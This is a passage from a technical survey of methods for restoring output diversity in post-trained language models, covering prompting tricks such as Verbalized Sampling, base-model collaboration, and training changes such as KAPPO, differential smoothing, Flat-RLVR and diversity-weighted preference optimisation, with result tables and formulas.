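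Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method alongside their account of typicality bias, argue that a sharpened model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. On this account, a model asked for one joke about coffee gives the same joke each time, but a model asked for a list gives several because a typical list contains different jokes. They expect that asking for probabilities as well will bring the list closer to the distribution the model learned in pretraining. The probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 gave for US states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset. Some of the variety also has a simpler explanation, which is that a model writing five answers in one reply can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them.

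In creative writing, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounted for nearly all the improvement in jokes but made almost no difference for stories, which improved when the list included probabilities.

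Large models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as small ones. The basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in small models. Versions that asked the model to reason first, or that spread the list over several turns, improved quality in large models. Raising the temperature as well added further variety.

The extra variety also helped when the text was used as training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems each and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Without fine-tuning, the smaller models averaged 32.8% accuracy on three benchmarks. Fine-tuning on problems from separate requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while problems from plain lists raised it to 34.3% and problems from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%.

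*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found that, on questions with many short answers, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered fewer of the possibilities than a prompt that simply asks for all the answers. After 100 answers, the simple prompt had covered 92.4% of the possibilities with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% for Verbalized Sampling. Asking for probabilities may therefore be unnecessary when the answers are easy to list. This result does not contradict the human ratings for poems and stories.

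### Adding a base model

A base model may still have variety that its post-trained version has lost. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the two versions write a text together. In a preliminary test with ten answers per prompt, the Llama 3 8B base model gave 8.1 different answers with an average quality score of 1.3, while the instruction-tuned version gave 2.6 with an average score of 7.6.

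BACo generates text with a base model and a tuned model, and can switch between them after each word. The best version uses the tuned model wherever the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Elsewhere, it uses the base model if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold. Raising the threshold increases diversity because the base model then writes more of the text. The tuned model always writes the first token, and the text can end only where the tuned model would most likely end it.

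Wang and colleagues plotted diversity against quality for 22 pairs of measures and computed the area under each method's curve. BACo averaged 0.40, the best earlier method 0.26, and the tuned model at various temperatures 0.19. Overall, they report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality. On NoveltyBench, however, switching between the models at random scored 0.45, against 0.47 for the best switching rule. The rule mattered more for diversity of meaning, where random switching scored 0.41 and the best rule 0.45. Still, most of the benefit came from including a base model; a pair of tuned models scored only 0.01.

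Four annotators found BACo's answers more diverse than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on real chat prompts. They also rated BACo's quality higher on NoveltyBench, giving it 4.0 out of 5 against 2.8 for the tuned model. But the researchers had matched the two systems on an automatic quality score of about 5.9, well below the 7.6 the tuned model scored in the preliminary test. The tuned model was probably running at a high temperature, so the ratings do not show that BACo writes better than a tuned model at its normal settings.

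BACo took 23 seconds per answer, compared with 10 for the tuned model alone, and used about twice the memory. At high thresholds, it tended to end answers too early. The researchers recommend content filters because more varied output can include more harmful text.

### Keeping track of earlier answers

A prompt that produces five different stories may produce the same five when it is run again. To prevent such repetition, Mozo Quesada and colleagues used a program that counts the character names the model has already used. The model proposes sets of names, and the program picks the most probable set in which every name accounts for less than 2% of the model's characters so far. This nearly eliminated repeated names but used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

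Simpler instructions were much less effective. Telling models to avoid clichéd names slightly increased repetition in 13 of the 20, though the overall change was not statistically significant. When models wrote the story with placeholders and filled in the names later, without a count, Elara was still the most common name in eight of 19 models.

A second model that reviewed each story and sent back overused names came close to the counting program, but its token use was unpredictable, ranging from 470 to 16,885 tokens per story. The same approach could work for anything a program can recognise and count, though using it on repeated plots would require a reliable way to tell when two plots are the same.

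Changing the language in which a model reasons can also add variety. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, report that pooling answers from several reasoning languages raises the maximum diversity that repeated sampling can reach.

### Access to the settings

Many commercial interfaces no longer let users change the temperature. In 2025, Anthropic let developers set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. Temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for that model. Moonshot AI uses fixed values of temperature and top-p for Kimi K2.6.

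OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* says that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. On the company's developer forum, a user in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, indicates that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is switched off.

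Users who can't change a model's settings can still ask for lists, vary their prompts and count the answers they get. EPIC needs the model's next-token probabilities, and the best form of BACo needs them from both the base and aligned versions, so these methods are mainly for people who run open-weight models themselves.

### Whether lost diversity can be regained

*PRISM* (2026), a paper on training for diversity (unrelated to the PRISM dataset), cites Karouzos and colleagues for the point that diversity loss can lie in the training data and the model's weights as well as in the sampling method. Some go further and hold that no generation method can restore the diversity that training removed.

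That claim is too strong for at least some tasks. The Llama model that named US states could still name every state. Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 at different stages of its training. The base model scored 45%. After DPO, the model scored 11% with ordinary requests but about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, two thirds of the base level. Training had changed which poem the model wrote for a simple request much more than the range of poems it could write.

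These percentages do not measure how many good ideas came back, because embedding distance also counts the base model's bad poems as variety. BACo's results do not show whether a tuned model still has the variety it no longer displays, because BACo gets its variety from the base model's weights. If anything, the failure of the pair of tuned models suggests that some variety is missing after tuning. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues found that a higher temperature recovered only a little of a trained model's lost pass@k.

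A direct test would collect the good ideas a base model produces for a prompt, group them by meaning, and count how many groups the post-trained model can still reach with each method.

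## Training methods that preserve diversity

Sampling methods and prompts can draw only on the variety that a model still has after training. Developers can preserve more of that variety by changing the penalty, reward, optimiser or examples used in training. The better methods treat correct answers differently from wrong ones, or easy problems differently from hard ones, because increasing randomness uniformly also makes errors more likely.

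### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the model's probabilities spread out. It brought modest gains at best in experiments by Cui et al. and by Jin et al.

Whether an entropy bonus helps seems to depend on how many correct solutions a problem has. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct correct solutions to 200 problems from each of four tasks and measured how the bonus changed pass@8.

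| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8, % |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0 |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0 |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0 |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4 |

An entropy penalty, which rewards certainty, had the opposite effect, improving results in mathematics but worsening them on Countdown. The comparison covers only four tasks, which differ in more than the number of solutions, but the pattern may explain why some researchers recommend raising entropy and others lowering it.

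A strong KL penalty keeps a model's outputs varied by limiting how much the model learns. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on formal theorems in Lean, using the same setup as He and colleagues. GRPO without a penalty raised pass@1 from 55.3% to 70.0% but lowered pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%. With a penalty of weight 0.1, pass@256 was 87.0%, but pass@1 reached only 60.7%, so the penalty removed almost two thirds of the gain in pass@1.

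### Training for pass@k

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives equal weight to raising a model's success rate on a problem from 0% to 10% and from 90% to 100%. Training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, gives more weight to problems the model seldom solves. With four attempts, going from 0% to 10% raises pass@k from 0% to 34%, while going from 90% to 100% raises it by only 0.01 percentage points.

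Earlier methods such as PKPO, which Walder and Karkhanis published in 2025, do this by sampling at least $k$ answers to each problem and scoring them together. Matrenok and colleagues show that this is unnecessary in theory. They prove that the best policy for pass@k with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is also the best policy for ordinary single-attempt reward, provided each problem has its own penalty weight:

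$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k(1-p)^{k-1}}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate of the optimal policy on that problem. The denominator is the slope of pass@k, the rate at which the chance of solving the problem within $k$ attempts rises with $p$. For $k=4$, the penalty is 250 times $\beta$ when $p=0.9$, equal to $\beta$ when $p$ is about 0.37, and about a third of $\beta$ when $p=0.1$.

The optimal success rate depends on the reference model's success rate $p_{\text{ref}}$ through an equation with exactly one solution:

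$$k(1-p)^{k-1}=\beta\log\frac{p\,(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 30 attempts and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal model for a single attempt solves it 99.9% of the time. The optimal model for four attempts solves it on only 55% of attempts, which gives it a 96% chance of at least one success in four.

The penalty weight is the same for every answer to a given problem, so equally rewarded correct answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. At its optimum, pass@k training shifts training effort between problems but does not make a rare method more common relative to a frequent one on the same problem.

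Matrenok and colleagues turn the formula into a training method called KAPPO. Before training, the starting model answers each problem 30 times to estimate $p_{\text{ref}}$. A program then solves the equation and adjusts either the penalty or, equivalently, the reward. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and the adjustment has to come after this step. With rewards of 0 and 1, the division would otherwise cancel any factor shared by all answers to the same problem.

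A version of KAPPO that samples one new answer per problem was compared with PKPO on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. The same problems were used to choose which checkpoints to report.

| Model | Training | pass@1, % | pass@16, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Before | 37.4 | 81.8 |
| | KAPPO, $k=2$ | 65.3 | 92.2 |
| | PKPO, $k=2$ | 66.1 | 92.5 |
| | KAPPO, $k=4$ | 64.5 | 92.5 |
| | PKPO, $k=4$ | 64.3 | 92.5 |
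| Qwen3 4B | Before | 23.9 | 77.8 |
| | KAPPO, $k=2$ | 57.3 | 89.4 |
| | PKPO, $k=2$ | 59.9 | 88.8 |
| | KAPPO, $k=4$ | 57.2 | 88.3 |
| | PKPO, $k=4$ | 57.9 | 89.2 |

The two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other whenever evaluation allowed the same number of attempts as training. On AIME 2026, which is newer than both models, single-attempt training gained most when few attempts were allowed. Training for two or four attempts usually gained less with few attempts but did better with many. The pattern was the same on hard programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed.

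KAPPO generated 128,000 answers during a training run, 75% fewer than the 512,000 PKPO generated at $k=4$. KAPPO also needed 225,000 answers for its initial estimates, so at $k=2$ a single KAPPO run generates more answers in total than a PKPO run (353,000 against 256,000). But the initial answers took only half an hour to generate, compared with 10 to 12 hours for training, and later runs with the same model and problems can reuse them.

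Pass@k training did less well in other tests. In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment, it raised pass@256 to 87.5% but left pass@1 almost unchanged at 55.9%. A variant tried by Gai and colleagues collapsed on Countdown.

### Differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues first prove that reinforcement learning has two biases towards correct answers that are already common. Their method changes the reward for individual answers, so it can alter the balance between different solutions to the same problem.

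Training is more likely to reinforce common correct answers than rare ones because a batch can miss the rare ones, a selection bias that Fan and colleagues analyze.

Reinforcement bias affects how much probability each correct answer gains. Even if training has found every correct answer, each one gains in proportion to its starting probability, so the ratios between them stay the same. The effect is weaker than its name suggests, because only selection bias changes those ratios.

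To counter both biases, the basic form of differential smoothing gives unlikely correct answers a larger reward and leaves the reward for wrong answers alone:

$$r_{\text{DS}}(y)=\begin{cases}1-\gamma\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y)&\text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\0&\text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal probabilities of correct answers are proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-\gamma/\beta}$. Setting $\gamma=\beta$ makes all correct answers equally likely, as Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation does for good answers. A smaller positive $\gamma$ reduces the differences between their probabilities but doesn't eliminate them.

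An example shows why the bonus should go only to correct answers. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 30% to correct answer A, 10% to correct answer B, and 0.1% to each of 600 wrong answers. The table shows the optimal policy for $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.25$.

| Bonus for unlikely answers | A, % | B, % | All wrong answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 21 | 17 |
| For every answer | 16 | 9 | 75 |
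| For correct answers only | 58 | 33 | 9 |

Either bonus reduces A's lead over B from 3:1 to about 1.7:1. But a bonus for every answer mostly raises the probability of errors, because there are many of them and each is unlikely.

Gai and colleagues state a theorem that differential smoothing can match or beat any such general bonus in both correctness and diversity while staying within the same distance of the base model. The printed inequality for diversity is reversed under the paper's own definition, but the surrounding text makes the intended claim clear.

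The tested version, DS-GRPO, also changes the training signal for wrong answers. It penalizes unlikely errors more than common ones, which counteracts training's tendency to spread errors out. The two changes together worked better than either alone. The method adds little computation because it needs only the probabilities of answers the model has already generated.

On five mathematics benchmarks, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, DS-GRPO raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. A comparison with the base model extended to 8,192 attempts:

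| Attempts | GRPO minus base, points | DS-GRPO minus base, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

DS-GRPO stayed ahead of the base model throughout, while GRPO fell behind it somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts. But GRPO was slightly better than DS-GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts, so DS-GRPO's advantage is less uniform than the paper suggests.

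### Flatness-seeking updates

Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, published in October, leave the reward unchanged and alter how the optimiser uses it. They apply sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique that looks for settings of the model's weights where small changes do little harm. If $L$ is the training loss and $\theta$ the weights, the program first moves a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the starting point, and takes its real step with that gradient:

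$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}\right)$$

Here, "flat" describes the loss around the current weights, not the distribution over tokens. To connect the two, Kim and colleagues compare a common correct answer with a rare one. They prove that the method limits how much the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grows if the flattening effect outweighs the terms the analysis leaves out. That condition is an assumption, but in a training run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gap grew less than under GRPO, and rare correct answers kept more probability.

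They added the technique to GRPO and to two variants, DAPO and CISPO, and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Algorithm | pass@1, %: ordinary, flat | pass@256, %: ordinary, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | 15.6, 15.2 | 64.8, 67.3 |
| | DAPO | 16.3, 16.3 | 65.2, 68.6 |
| | CISPO | 15.7, 15.6 | 65.5, 68.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | GRPO | 6.5, 6.5 | 48.4, 50.4 |
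| | DAPO | 6.7, 6.4 | 47.9, 49.1 |
| | CISPO | 6.7, 6.6 | 47.4, 48.7 |

Each figure comes from only three runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for pass@256 overlap in all six comparisons. A small benefit is still plausible because the differences consistently favor the method. The evidence is clearer for code, where the method reached a pass@256 of 89.6%, compared with 85.6% for GRPO. However, its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's (54.5% compared with 56.7%), and the starting model still had the highest pass@256, at 91.5%.

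The technique requires a second gradient, but the researchers use it only on every fifth or tenth update. Those updates took 0.4% longer on a 3-billion-parameter model. Using the technique more often improved results when the model had many attempts but reduced single-attempt accuracy.

### Other divergences

Several researchers blame the loss of variety on the reverse KL penalty and propose replacing it. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that both directions of the penalty preserve the proportions of equally rewarded answers at the optimum, but the two can still act differently during training. Estimates of the reverse KL usually use the current policy's answers, so they omit any solution method the policy has stopped using. Estimates of the forward KL use the starting model's answers, which still include that method.

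*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty to preserve what a model can already do. The method first has the starting model answer every training problem several times, then divides the problems by how often it succeeds. On problems the model has nearly mastered, training applies only a penalty for moving away from a stored correct answer. On all the others, training uses only the reward, so the model is free to explore. Pass@k training makes a similar distinction gradually, by strengthening the penalty as the success rate rises.

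With the forward KL, the rehearsal part is in effect supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's correct answers. Li and colleagues also tested the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If the policy's probability for a stored answer falls to a hundredth of its original value, the forward KL adds a penalty of $\ln 100$, or 4.6. The JS penalty is 0.32 and cannot exceed 0.35, so it penalizes the complete loss of an answer much less.

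Li and colleagues report that both versions beat GRPO on pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and in writing database queries, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained by the usual methods solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. The stored answers also remove the need to run a reference model during training. But the experiments change both the type of divergence and the problems it applies to, so the type of divergence may not account for the whole gain.

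Kruszewski and colleagues start from the distribution they want. It gives wrong answers zero probability and keeps the correct ones in the base model's proportions. If the base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, their targets are 0.75 and 0.25. The method, α-DPG, then rewards each answer according to how its target probability $p(y)$ compares with its current probability $\pi(y)$:

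$$\hat r(y)=\min\left\{\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1,\;10\right\}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the forward KL, and moving it towards 1 approaches the reverse KL. If the policy gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05, their rewards at $\alpha=0$ are 0.25 and 4, so training strongly favours the less likely one. At $\alpha=0.999$, both rewards are almost exactly 0. Wrong answers get −1 at every setting, so training with $\alpha$ near 1 amounts to using an ordinary reward for correctness.

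The researchers tested the resulting provers on 200 theorems, so half a percentage point of pass@256 corresponds to one theorem.

| Training | pass@1, % | pass@256, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with He and colleagues' reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.96$ | 69.6 | 86.0 |
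| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.995$ | 72.0 | 82.5 |

At $\alpha=0.96$, the method was nearly as accurate as GRPO when each had one attempt per theorem, and it solved ten more theorems than GRPO when each had 256. At $\alpha=0.25$, it solved only two more theorems than pass@k training. Low values of $\alpha$ are unstable without the cap of 10, and all the evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute GRPO's narrowing to the reverse KL, but their ordinary GRPO run had no KL penalty. They leave open whether $\alpha$ matters because it changes the path of training or because it changes which approximation a network reaches when it cannot match the target exactly.

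### Rewarding variety in open-ended text

Stories and poems have no automatic check for correctness, so methods for open-ended text need measures of both quality and variety. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, surveys several such methods that change which answers the model learns from.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how developers choose pairs of answers for preference training. Developers usually pair the best answer in a batch with the worst. With DivPO, they use the most unusual good answer as the preferred example and the most typical bad answer as the rejected one. If five good stories are about a lighthouse keeper and one is about a beekeeper, the beekeeper story becomes the preferred example even if it scores slightly lower. Lanchantin and colleagues reported 45.6% more variety in invented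 personal details, such as names and jobs, and 74.6% more in stories, with similar quality ratings.

Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, train on the usual preference pairs but give more weight to pairs whose preferred answer differs more from other answers to the same prompt. The model therefore learns more from good stories that are unusual. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories as diverse as those in a human-written collection and similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

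DARLING, a 2025 method from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A trained classifier identifies which answers in a group have the same meaning, and DARLING multiplies each answer's quality by a score for how different it is. Suppose the difference score is the fraction of the other answers that have a different meaning. In a group of eight, an answer with quality 0.9 that has the same meaning as six others receives $0.9\times\tfrac17\approx0.13$, while a unique answer with quality 0.6 receives the full 0.6. The classifier needs to be accurate, because a paraphrase that it mistakes for a new idea could receive several times the reward it should.

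The DARLING paper reports that its method produced better and more novel outputs than training for quality alone on five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing. In competition mathematics, DARLING improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

Spectrum Tuning (Sorensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the lack of multiple reference answers per prompt. It fine-tunes a model on more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, chosen because they have many valid answers, such as the varied opinions of survey respondents. Ordinary log loss then teaches the model to reproduce the spread of answers. In the experiments, the tuned model covered more of the possible outputs than an ordinary instruction-tuned model and often matched target distributions better than the pretrained model.

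Slocum and colleagues' separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy serve the same purpose within preference training, without a measure of which answers are unusual.

### When a more peaked start helps

*Diversity or Precision?* (December 2025) found that a less varied starting model can be better for later reinforcement learning, contrary to the assumption behind all of these methods that variety is worth protecting. The paper treats next-token prediction as a one-step reinforcement learning problem, in which the model earns a reward for choosing the token that comes next. Ordinary log loss corresponds to a reward of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Changing this reward during pretraining makes the model more or less concentrated on the correct token. The paper also treats likely and unlikely wrong tokens differently.

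Pretraining that favoured precision gave better reasoning after reinforcement learning than pretraining that favoured high entropy, possibly because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to learn from. If a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, the model solves the problem in 0.5% of attempts, and only 4% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it succeeds in 22% of attempts, and 86% of groups contain a correct answer.

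This is consistent with the evidence that narrowing can hurt. Narrowing helps a model find solutions when it removes tokens that lead to errors, but limits which problems the model can solve later when it removes alternative correct methods. A single entropy figure cannot distinguish these two effects. The result also concerns reasoning, so starting from a more peaked distribution might still make stories more alike.

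### What the tests measured

The reasoning methods have mostly been tested on small models, with pass@k as the main measure of diversity.

| Method | What it changes | Largest model, parameters | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAPPO | Penalty or reward for each problem | 7 billion | Mathematics, code |
| Differential smoothing | Reward for each answer | 8 billion | Mathematics, Countdown |
| Flat-RLVR | Optimiser's update | 3 billion | Mathematics, code |
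| Li and colleagues' method | Divergence, on mastered problems | 32 billion | Mathematics, database queries |
| α-DPG | Target distribution and divergence | 7 billion | Formal proof |

Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, so Kruszewski and colleagues also counted the lemmas and proof steps their models used. Models with more varied proofs generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. On one theorem, the GRPO-trained model produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

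None of these papers tests the methods in the table on creative writing. The studies of open-ended text rely largely on automatic measures, including some that the training rewards. Chung and colleagues also asked people to judge their models' stories, which is a better test of whether readers notice the difference.
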